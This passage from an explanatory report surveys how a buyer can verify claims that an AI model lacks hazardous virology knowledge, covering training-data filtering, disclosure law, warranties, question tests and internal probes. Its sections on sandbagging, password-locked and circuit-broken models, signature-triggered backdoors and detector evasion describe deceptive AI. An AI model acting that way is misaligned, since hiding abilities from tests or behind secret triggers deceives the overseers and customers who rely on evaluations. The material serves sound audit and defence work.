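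A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. The team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After the same training to reduce refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology tests, so the team concluded that the halving had no substantial effect.

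That isn't very surprising, since half a dataset still contains a lot of biology and important facts tend to appear in many documents. The comparison also involved two different models, and the team names the halving as the difference between them, not the CBRN filter. So it is weak evidence about the filter mentioned in the model card. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite it as a case where filtering failed, which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. They add that such cases are hard to compare because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered out and how much compute it used to do so.

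The weights of gpt-oss are public, so a buyer can test the model as much as it likes. But the buyer can't check the filter, because OpenAI released neither the filter nor the data. Three outside reviewers examined OpenAI's method for fine-tuning the model towards dangerous abilities, but not the filter, and OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

### Excluded viruses in Evo 2 and ESM3-open

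Developers of biological models often make a more specific claim. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues' *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes excluding viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data. A biologist can apply that rule to most viruses, which makes it better than "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". However, the rule covers only viruses. The training data includes more than 113,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea, and the team's description of that data mentions no similar exclusion for bacteria that cause disease.

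The team then checked whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was bad at predicting DNA from the excluded viruses, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results. When the researchers tried to get it to produce such proteins, the output was effectively random. They warn that later training for a specific task may get around the exclusion, and the fine-tuning studies of Evo 2 have since partly confirmed this.

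The Evo 2 paper also gives a total for each kind of sequence in the training data, but not how much the exclusion removed. Brixi and colleagues refer readers to the paper on the previous model, Evo 1, for the exclusion rule, because they reused that model's dataset. Evo 2 added trillions of nucleotides (the letters of DNA) from new sources, including 854 billion from metagenomes, which is DNA that researchers sequence in bulk from places like ocean water and animal guts without first separating the organisms. Such samples could easily contain viral DNA. The team describes filtering this material for length and duplication, but doesn't mention a step for finding viruses that infect eukaryotes. There may well have been one, since the collection came from an earlier study with its own curation, but readers can't tell from the description.

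Evo 2's developers published its whole training dataset, OpenGenome2, so anyone with enough storage and some skill can search it for viral genomes. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a look back at the model's first year, people have downloaded the dataset more than 48,000 times. The downloads don't show that anybody has searched it for viruses, but a false claim of exclusion would be risky because a search could expose it.

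A claim like this also loses detail as people repeat it. NVIDIA, which helped build the model, lists "Viruses of Eukaryotes excluded" under "Safety" in a table of features. A commentary on governance, *The time window before biological AI spreads*, describes the excluded viruses as those that can infect human cells, a narrower group. Neither version is badly wrong, but a buyer who relied on them would miss the warning about later training.

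The wording matters more for ESM3-open, an open-weight protein model. Its developers wrote that they had removed its capability to follow prompts related to viruses and toxins. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a different biological model, describes the safeguard as filtering viral sequences and "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most tightly, out of the training data. The developers' own wording could mean that they only suppressed the capability, without filtering the data. They may well have done both, but a buyer who has seen only one of these descriptions can't tell. Neither description includes the rule for recognising a viral sequence or the number removed, so the buyer would have to look for both in the developers' technical papers. With the weights, the buyer could test the claim about prompts fairly easily, but the claim about training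 data would be much harder to check.

Some developers disclose that their training data includes human pathogens, sometimes with figures. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that 0.2 percent of its training viruses infect humans and 1 percent infect mammals, and that four of the human viruses are on a US government list of bioterrorism agents. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* also acknowledges training on human pathogen sequences, but argues that the risk is low because its models analyse sequences and don't generate new ones. A buyer may disagree with either judgment, but a figure such as 0.2 percent is more useful than a claim, without details, to have excluded such data, because the buyer knows how much was included.

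### How much companies disclose

The best measurements of disclosure come from an annual index led by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a question about whether the company discloses a particular fact. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the research team compiled reports on the other six from public material. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

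The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of that drop must come from a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the team had deliberately set stricter standards. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computing it had used for training.

Training data was the weakest area. The table gives the share of available points each company earned on two groups of indicators. Data acquisition covers where the data came from, and data properties covers its size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can see or reproduce it.

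| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Even IBM's perfect marks wouldn't settle the biotech firm's question. For most kinds of data, the index covers only the five largest sources, and dangerous virology will never be among them. Three further indicators cover how and why a company processes its data, including any filtering. None of them specifically covers hazardous material, so a company could presumably earn those points by explaining well how it removes duplicates.

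The three highest scorers overall, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may mean that business customers ask more questions. But not every company that sells to businesses is willing to disclose. Ten of the 23 companies the team approached did not take part, and one of them said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company focused on enterprise customers.

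Publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about data either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30 out of 100 overall on the index. The index covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, so individual scores may have changed, but Mozilla's newer survey, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), found a similar gap. None of the sixteen notable open releases it covered came with the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

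### What the law gives a buyer

The firm may be entitled to more than the seller publishes, depending on where the firm does business. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the type and origin of the training data and the methods used to curate it. Filtering out hazardous virology is a method of curation, so a firm selling its assistant in Europe has a reasonable basis for asking about it.

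The buyer shouldn't expect a very full answer. The duty lets the developer protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the annex doesn't mention error rates or the amount of data removed. The Act reserves more detail for regulators, who can ask for the number of data points and the developer's measures to detect unsuitable sources.

Article 53 also requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's template asks for the broad types of data and, for text collected from the web, the largest sources, which for most developers means the top 10 percent of domains by volume. As with the transparency index, the template favours big sources over dangerous ones. The list might include a university website without showing whether the developer kept its virology papers.

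A buyer of an open model can demand less. If a developer releases a model under a free and open-source licence with public weights, the Act exempts it from supplying the documentation for downstream companies, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The developer must still publish the summary. These duties apply to general-purpose models, so they may not cover specialised models like Evo 2. The Commission started enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026, and developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

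California's Training Data Transparency Act, the most relevant US law on training data, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories, including how they acquired the data and how they cleaned or filtered it (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). OpenAI's summary lists publicly available internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. That description would fit almost any large language model, so a buyer worried about virology learns nothing from it. Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the law, lost in federal court in March 2026 and is appealing.

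Orr doubts that longer lists of contents would help much. He mainly objects that published summaries make an improvised process look orderly and leave out the reasons for each choice. He is mostly concerned with bias and copyright, but his objection also applies to filtering. A developer might loosen a filter halfway through because it was removing too much ordinary biology, or skip it for a dataset that arrived late. An accurate summary could omit both decisions, even though either could matter more to the firm than the filter's general design.

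Another Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, deals with dangerous capabilities rather than data. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including serious help with biological weapons, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The prohibition could help a buyer because it exposes the developer to legal trouble for careless safety claims. But the law applies only to developers of models trained with the most compute, so it probably doesn't cover a company selling a modest AI laboratory assistant.

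### What a warranty adds

If the seller won't show its data, the firm can ask for a warranty, a contract term that makes the seller liable if a stated claim is false, usually whether or not the seller knew. A warranty makes careless claims expensive for the seller, though it gives the firm no direct evidence about the weights. Negotiating one can also show how confident the seller is, for example if it advertises a model as free of dangerous virology but will warrant only that it made "reasonable efforts" to filter the data.

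A breach would be hard to prove. The firm would have to discover that the knowledge is in the model, then show that it was there on delivery and didn't come from the firm's own fine-tuning or its library of papers. That requires much the same evidence the firm lacked when it bought the model. Contracts also commonly cap what a seller has to pay, and a refund to the firm wouldn't help the victims of a biological attack, most of whom would not be parties to the contract.

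A warranty about the seller's process is more useful to the buyer than a promise that the model contains no dangerous knowledge, especially since the parties may dispute what counts as "dangerous". The seller could warrant that it ran a named filter over all its training data, including the fine-tuning data, that the filter removed a stated share of documents, and that it missed a stated share of the hazardous ones in a labelled test. The seller's records can prove or disprove each of these claims. The buyer could also ask for the right to send in an auditor, and for notice if the seller later finds a mistake.

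Someone who downloads a free model usually gets no warranty. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that provides the work "as is" and disclaims warranties.

Liability can also make developers disclose less. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies both tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. They suggest that publishing such results could expose a company to lawsuits from customers who are later harmed. A warranty has force because the buyer can sue if it is false, but the risk of being sued also gives the seller's lawyers a reason to keep the model card vague.

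### Why developers keep quiet

Copyright may currently be the biggest reason for secrecy. Anthropic settled one lawsuit over its training data for $1.5 billion, and Orr thinks such litigation discourages disclosure, as do Wan and colleagues. A detailed list of sources could become evidence in another lawsuit. Developers also regard their data as a trade secret. xAI argued in court that California's law unconstitutionally takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. The court was not persuaded, but the commercial concern is real because choosing and cleaning data is a large part of what makes one model better than another.

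Safety is another reason to limit disclosure about how hazardous data was filtered. A complete list of the documents that a virology filter removed would show someone planning an attack what to read, and a precise description of the filter could help people work out what it misses.

These are decent reasons for withholding the data or the filter, but much weaker reasons for withholding the figures a buyer needs most. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) reports the share of documents that its filters removed in each phase of training. Neither that figure nor a filter's error rate on a labelled sample directs an attacker to a particular paper or reveals whether the developer copied a particular novel.

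Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index already make this kind of partial disclosure about a more sensitive subject, how they protect their weights from theft. Anthropic and Google are among them, although both cite security as a reason for not disclosing other information. Wan and colleagues think such general descriptions do little or no harm to security.

They also argue that outside pressures can't fully explain why companies withhold information, because companies in similar circumstances disclose very different amounts. IBM earned every available point for openness about its data, computing and methods. The comparison is a little unfair to the largest developers, since IBM puts the total cost of its model at about $10 million and has less to lose by describing it. Still, Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland released a national language model with its weights,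 data and training code, so full disclosure is possible for at least some developers.

A seller that can't publish its figures could still share them with the buyer under a confidentiality agreement. Copyright, trade secrets and the fear of helping attackers are poor reasons to refuse to give one customer an error rate in private. If the seller refuses, the most likely explanation may be that it never measured the error rate.

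## Testing the model by asking it questions

The biotech firm doesn't need the seller's help to run a black-box test, which uses only the model's answers. Such tests provide the only kind of evidence that many buyers can produce themselves.

### How a test works

The firm starts by choosing questions. It could use WMDP's 1,273 public biology questions or pay a virologist to write new ones. New questions cost more, but the developer can't have prepared the model for them.

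The firm then asks each question in several ways, because a model that fails on one wording may succeed on another. The firm can paraphrase the question, translate it, remove the answer options, or show the model some solved examples first. A program can score multiple-choice answers, but an expert or another language model has to grade open-ended ones.

The resulting score means little until the firm compares it with what guessing would give and, preferably, with the score of a similar model that had the chance to learn the material. O'Brien and colleagues had an ideal comparison in their unfiltered model, which got only 53 percent of the WMDP biology questions right. A filtered model's 40 percent was therefore a smaller drop than it would seem next to a perfect score. A buyer has to use another model of about the same size and general ability, which will differ in many ways besides the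 filter.

### What a score near chance can hide

On 1,273 four-option questions, a model that guesses every time gets about 318 right on average, or 25 percent. Luck moves the score up or down a little. The typical size of that movement, the standard error, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. About 95 percent of pure guessers would therefore score between 22.6 and 27.4 percent.

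A model that can answer 3 percent of the questions, about 38, and guesses on the rest has an expected score of 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.25, or roughly 27 percent, which is within the range for pure guessing. Slightly more than half the time, the firm would wrongly conclude that the model had guessed every answer. Adding questions narrows the range slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many.

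*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. The paper compares this to the burden of proof in court. If the firm presumes that the model lacks the knowledge, a score of 27 percent doesn't overturn that presumption, and a smaller test makes overturning it even harder. If the firm instead presumes that the model has the knowledge, the seller has to supply evidence that it doesn't, which seems more sensible for a claim about dangerous knowledge.

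Open questions avoid part of this problem because a guess rarely produces a correct, detailed answer. Suppose the firm asks 300 open questions and gets no correct answers. If the model's true success rate were 1 percent, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The firm can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent.

That limit applies only to questions of the same kind, asked in the same way. A model within the limit could also still answer some questions correctly, about five in every thousand if its success rate is half a percent.

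### Questions a model can answer without knowing

A model without the knowledge can score much higher on WMDP than the 25 percent assumed in the calculation above. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent of the biology questions right.

Three language models given WMDP's answer options without the questions picked the right answer 50 to 55 percent of the time. Exposure to the test in training probably doesn't explain these scores, because the best one came from Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

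All three models correctly guessed the answers to the same 405 questions, and removing those questions left the stricter 868-question version. The table shows how much the guessable questions raised the scores.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

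Even on the 868 questions, the filtered models scored about 9 points above chance, far more than luck would explain. But they scored at chance on the version without answer options, so some of those 9 points probably come from skill at multiple-choice tests. A buyer who saw only the 40 percent in the first column might conclude that the filter had failed.

The version without answer options leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without them, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option. This version is the better test of the two, but it requires the model's output probabilities. A firm that can't get them can ask open questions instead and pay to have the answers graded.

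### Topics outside the test

WMDP is weakest on some of the most sensitive material because Li and colleagues deliberately left gaps in it. Its biology questions deal mostly with agents that could cause a pandemic, and only some concern weapons such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person. The team also left out further information about how an attacker might release a pandemic agent, and other areas it thought unsafe to list in public.

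Li and colleagues infer from a low WMDP score that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. This is reasonable if the developer removed a whole field from the training data, because that would have removed most of the untested topics along with the tested ones. It is less convincing if the developer used WMDP to decide what to unlearn and when to stop.

A fixed set of questions can also miss very large changes in a model. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless knowledge that unlearning had accidentally destroyed. They tested models treated with four unlearning methods that had seemed to do little damage on standard benchmarks.

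The team took keywords from the material the models were meant to forget and had a language model write innocent questions around them. If the forgotten text explained how to mix an explosive, a new question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. In one result the team highlights, a language-model grader gave the lowest mark to 75.2 percent of the answers to such questions, although the original model could answer them.

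A wider search, on topics unrelated to the forgotten material, produced a failure rate of 98.7 percent. That figure is less informative because the team trained a program to find questions the models would fail and kept the worst.

Ko and colleagues recommend writing new questions for each model rather than relying on a fixed set. They studied lost knowledge, but standard tests that can miss losses this big can presumably also miss hazardous knowledge that remains. They also warn that multiple-choice scores may not reflect how well a model writes long answers, which is what a laboratory assistant mostly does.

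### Refusals, weak tests and deliberate failure

A model may refuse a question it could answer, and Li and colleagues note that attackers can get round refusal training. In the example where the model answered none of the 300 open questions correctly, every reply could have been a refusal. The 1 percent limit would then apply only to people who don't try to get round a refusal. The firm should count refusals separately and treat those questions as unanswered.

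A weak test can also make a model look ignorant. O'Brien and colleagues worried that their filter had removed quiz-like documents along with the biology, leaving the filtered models bad at quizzes rather than ignorant of virology. To check, they trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their keyword list flagged. Both models improved by about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap of nearly 10 points between them remained. The filtered model therefore most likely scored low because it lacked the knowledge.

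The firm can't run that check through a paid interface, but it can try different wordings, show the model solved examples and ask the same question repeatedly. A seller testing its own model has little reason to try as hard, because every extra correct answer weakens its claim that the knowledge is absent. The firm should therefore ask how the seller tested the model as well as what the model scored.

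A model may also perform worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer may have trained it to do so, or the model may respond differently to inputs that look like a test. Casper and colleagues note that developers who know the test questions can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Keeping the questions private helps prevent this, but it doesn't help if the model avoids the whole subject.

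Kaleem's suppressed models gave answers that looked much like ignorance. On four-option questions, guessing should score about 25 percent. A score well below that would be a warning sign, because a model usually has to know the right answer to avoid it consistently, but a score of 25 percent would not.

### Behaviour hidden behind a secret input

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be found by asking the model questions.

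"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly makes the model approve any application with a particular tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, and then sells this information to applicants. The bank can check the model's accuracy on thousands of ordinary applications without discovering the backdoor.

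The construction uses digital signatures, a standard cryptographic tool. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. The backdoored model checks every input for a valid signature. Ordinary inputs don't contain one, so the model processes them normally. When the key's holder submits a signed input, the backdoor changes the output.

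According to the theorem, every training procedure has a backdoored version whose models no efficient tester can tell apart from the normal ones using only inputs and outputs. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved this assumption, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

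With this construction, even someone who reads the model's weights can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, though they might notice the signature check. The same paper proves a stronger theorem, in which someone who has both the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor at all. The theorem applies only to a simple kind of network with a random first layer, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The dishonest trainer needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

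The theorems concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, not models that write text. But the signature construction adds a check to an existing model without depending on how that model works, so it is easy to imagine a similar trick for a language model. Such a model would produce virology only for someone with the key, and it would pass every test in this section. An honest seller has no reason to build one, so the theorems matter more to a defence agency buying from a supplier it distrusts than to the biotech firm.

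A backdoor may also come from an outsider who slips bad examples into the developer's training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such backdoors can't be hidden as well if the secret rule enters training only through the labels on the examples. If training can teach the model the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

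Kaneko's result is little help to a buyer who can only ask the model questions, because it assumes the defender has the model's weights and a supply of inputs already labeled as triggers or non-triggers. It also doesn't cover a seller who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A test through a paid interface covers only the model the provider served that day. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists models a provider might substitute for the advertised one, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a model from another family or a fine-tuned variant. A replacement could have hazardous knowledge that the tested model lacked.

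*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) looked for such differences in commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Llama's weights are public, so the researchers could run the genuine models themselves. They asked the services and the genuine models to continue snippets of Wikipedia, then tested statistically whether both sets of outputs could have come from the same model.

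In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 services tested differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed from the genuine model more than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money or set it up wrongly.

Unofficial resellers seem to be worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official versions are unavailable. They tested 24 model offerings from three popular resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, and eleven failed. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers that looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial with known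 models, the tool wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine services and missed 5 percent of substitutions, so its errors are unlikely to account for eleven failures.

An ordinary benchmark might not have exposed these swaps. At one reseller, Qwen2.5-7B seemed to have replaced GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9 percent on a set of hard science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 44.6 percent, and did much worse only on competition mathematics.

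All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model on the fingerprint test, yet they scored about 37 percent on medical exam questions, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. Somebody testing for hazardous knowledge through such a service could easily conclude that the model lacks it when the problem is the service.

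The newest and cheapest test, from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is to ask a model many times to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Models tend to favour different options when they choose "at random", so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. With 250 requests, costing between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents on the four models priced, the test detected most cases where one of 16 current models was swapped for another.

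Changes other than a model swap can also set off these tests. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a different model 78 percent of the time and a slight change in the randomness of the same model's answers 8 percent of the time, but it flagged the same model 61 percent of the time after a switch between minimum and high reasoning effort. Miao and colleagues add that a provider might recognise test questions and treat them differently from ordinary traffic.

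All these methods need a trustworthy copy of the real model for comparison, and the seller may be the biotech firm's only source of one. The firm can at least save the answers it gets on the day of its test and compare them with later ones, a use that Gao and colleagues suggest for their method. This would show whether the model had changed since the test. A firm that downloads the weights and runs them itself avoids the problem.

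### Whether question tests are enough for an audit

Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access can't support a rigorous audit. Besides the limits of any finite set of questions, they point out that a tester who sees only the whole system's behaviour can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. Questions also can't show how easily fine-tuning would restore an ability the developer had trained away.

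Checks on a model's outputs have performed poorly even at the narrower task of confirming that unlearning took place. In Zhou and colleagues (2026), such checks accepted about 97 percent of false submissions.

Companies have an interest in this argument. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

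*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives the best defence of question tests, describing black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have. The same training data can produce many different models, so even a full inspection of the data leaves doubt about how the finished model behaves. A question test examines the model itself. It also works on any model without adjustment, so a buyer can put the same questions to several sellers' models. It reveals no trade secrets, so sellers have fewer excuses for refusing.

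Many users also see only a model's answers. If a determined tester can't get dangerous virology information from a paid interface, an ordinary customer probably can't either, even if the weights contain it. This argument is much weaker for a model that people can download and fine-tune.

The paper goes too far when it says that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. The substitution audits show that a provider can serve a different model, and a model may behave differently when tested. The paper concedes that black-box access isn't sufficient for every purpose, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears to.

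For the firm's question, the objections are stronger than the defence because the seller is claiming an absence. Question tests are still the right place to start, since they cost little and could expose a false claim before the firm pays for more difficult tests.

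## Testing the model with access to its weights

If the biotech firm downloads an open-weight model, or negotiates a licence that includes the weights, it can run white-box tests, which read or change what is inside the model. Some of these tests examine the model's internal activity while it reads a question, to check whether the answer is present even if the model doesn't give it. Relearning tests fine-tune the model under controlled conditions to measure how much training it takes to bring back missing knowledge.

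### How a fact can be inside a model but not in its answers

Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its internal activity. The model's last step converts the final list into a score for every possible next token. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that this last step can hide information. Suppose a fact affects the internal activity only along one direction, and a step of length one in that direction changes the scores by at most ε. (This ignores any change that raises all the scores equally, since that doesn't affect the answer.) Then

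information about the fact in the output ≤ ε² × V

where V measures how much the activity along that direction varies with the fact. The information in the internal activity itself doesn't depend on ε. If ε is tiny, the output reveals almost nothing about the fact, however clearly the internal activity encodes it. The theorem shows only that unlearning could work this way. Whether it does is a question for experiments.

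### A lie detector for language models

In the Concealed Information Test, a technique from forensic psychology, an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. Someone who knows about the crime should react more strongly to the true detail. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies this idea to language models in a method called Probe of Internal Recognition.

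The tester gives the model multiple-choice questions and records its internal activity, x, at the end of each answer option. Using questions that the model is known to answer correctly, the tester computes

w = average of (x for the right option − mean x for the wrong options)

The direction w represents what right options have in common, inside this model, that wrong ones lack. For a new question, the tester scores each option j as

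r_j = x_j · w

and takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model "recognises", which is shorthand for a pattern in the numbers. In one test, ten known questions were enough to find a good direction. A direction that Dingeto computed from one set of questions also worked nearly as well on others, so the biotech firm could probably calibrate the method on ordinary general-knowledge questions.

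Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give wrong answers. The method still identified the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 on questions the models could answer, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions they couldn't. Guessing would score 0.25. The method also worked on models that other researchers had trained to hide knowledge, with an accuracy of 0.93 on a model that withheld answers unless it received a password and 0.90 on one treated with circuit breaking. A model whose seller used circuit breaking and described the knowledge as removed would therefore probably fail this test.

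By contrast, when Dingeto applied the unlearning method RMU to Gemma 2, a 9-billion-weight model from Google, accuracy on the unlearned questions fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never known. On a Qwen model that others had put through unlearning, accuracy on biology fell from 0.85 to 0.36 with RMU and to 0.38 with NPO. When Dingeto targeted only cybersecurity, accuracy on biology also fell, from 0.91 to 0.68.

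A low score is some evidence of removal, but Dingeto's definition of removal is fairly weak. He counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, and accepts that fine-tuning may still restore some of it. The method also can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. The firm might not care about that difference when it buys the model, but it matters if erased knowledge is easier to restore than new knowledge is to teach.

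Reisizadeh and colleagues give another reason for caution. They trained a small decoder to write out answers from a model's internal activity, using 80 percent of a set of WMDP biology questions, and tested it on the rest. It recovered substantial content from versions of Zephyr-7B after four methods had supposedly removed the knowledge, including RMU, which simpler probes had suggested worked well. Zephyr was also one of Dingeto's less convincing cases, with accuracy still at 0.46 after RMU and 0.51 after NPO, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Part of the decoder's success may come from its own training or from good guesses. The team couldn't tell how much, because they had no version of Zephyr that had never learned the biology.

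Dingeto also built a detector that flags a model for hiding an answer when its output differs from the option it recognises. The detector needs a checkpoint from before any unlearning or training to hide answers. Access to the weights helped modestly. On a model Dingeto had trained to underperform, the detector's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the outputs. On the password-locked model it scored 0.89 against 0.85, and on the circuit-broken one the two detectors were about equal. Combining them gave the best results, at 0.93 and 0.90.

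A model trained to evade the method can defeat it, so a good result is limited evidence for a buyer who distrusts the seller. This is less of a concern if the seller merely overestimated its own unlearning, because it would have had no reason to train the model that way.

### Traces of the forgotten texts

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained a simple classifier to use a model's internal activity to distinguish texts in the forget set (the material that unlearning was meant to remove) from other texts. They did this for both the original model and the unlearned one. They define residual knowledge as the information that both models hold about which texts belonged to the forget set.

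The answer for each text is yes or no, so a model can hold at most 1 bit. On a benchmark of fictional authors, the crudest unlearning method left 0.39 to 0.45 bits in three models. RMU left the least, at 0.07 to 0.09 bits. Models retrained without the forget set held 0.002 to 0.003 bits, so even RMU left at least 20 times as much as retraining.

RMU therefore looks nearly clean in most of Dingeto's tests but not in this one. Dingeto tests whether the right answer to a question can still be read from a model's internal activity, while Goel and colleagues test whether that activity still distinguishes the texts the model was supposed to forget. The results can differ because a model could lose the knowledge in a text and still recognize the text.

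Dingeto's test is more relevant to the claim that a model is "free of dangerous virology", because a faint trace of having processed a paper won't help anyone build a weapon. The test by Goel and colleagues suits a person who has asked a company to delete their data, but its results have some bearing on hazardous knowledge. Across models of up to 7 billion weights, residual knowledge correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with how well fine-tuning reversed the unlearning. The team worked with material it had added by fine-tuning, so the figures may differ for virology that a model learned during a long pretraining run.

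To repeat this test, the firm would need copies of the model from before and after unlearning, as well as the forget set. Even a cooperative seller should refuse to share the forget set for virology.

### Comparing the model before and after unlearning

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, who showed how easily false submissions (models that had not really unlearned anything) pass checks on outputs, also built a check that works on internal activity. It runs the original and the supposedly unlearned model on the same examples and measures four kinds of change:

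- which parts of the model are most active
- how far the internal activity has moved
- whether an example still has the same nearest neighbours, meaning the examples that produce the most similar activity
- how closely it still resembles other examples of its kind

Any further training changes a model somewhat, so the check also measures these changes on examples the model was meant to keep. Shuffling the labels "forgotten" and "kept" many times then shows how large a difference could arise by chance. The claim of unlearning passes only if at least two of the four measures show a larger difference than that.

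The check rejected 99.5 percent of false submissions when the request was to forget a whole category of images, and 99.8 percent when it was to forget particular images. It accepted 98.9 percent of genuine unlearning runs for whole categories and 94.9 percent for particular images, averaged over six methods. Each comparison took a few seconds.

These results are excellent, but they come from a fairly easy version of the problem. The false submissions changed the model's answers and left its internal activity untouched, which is what the check looks for. The check also accepted the claim 84 percent of the time when the developer had removed only three quarters of a category. For a buyer of a "virology-free" model, the remaining quarter could be the hazardous part.

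All the experiments used image classifiers, with clearly labelled examples to forget. Nobody has shown that the check works on a language model, where knowledge of one virus may be spread over thousands of documents that also contain harmless biology.

The verifier needs a system it can trust to run both models and report their internal activity accurately, but it doesn't need the weights themselves. A seller that wants to keep its weights private might find this acceptable. It would still have to supply examples of what it removed and let someone run the original model, and an unfriendly seller would do neither.

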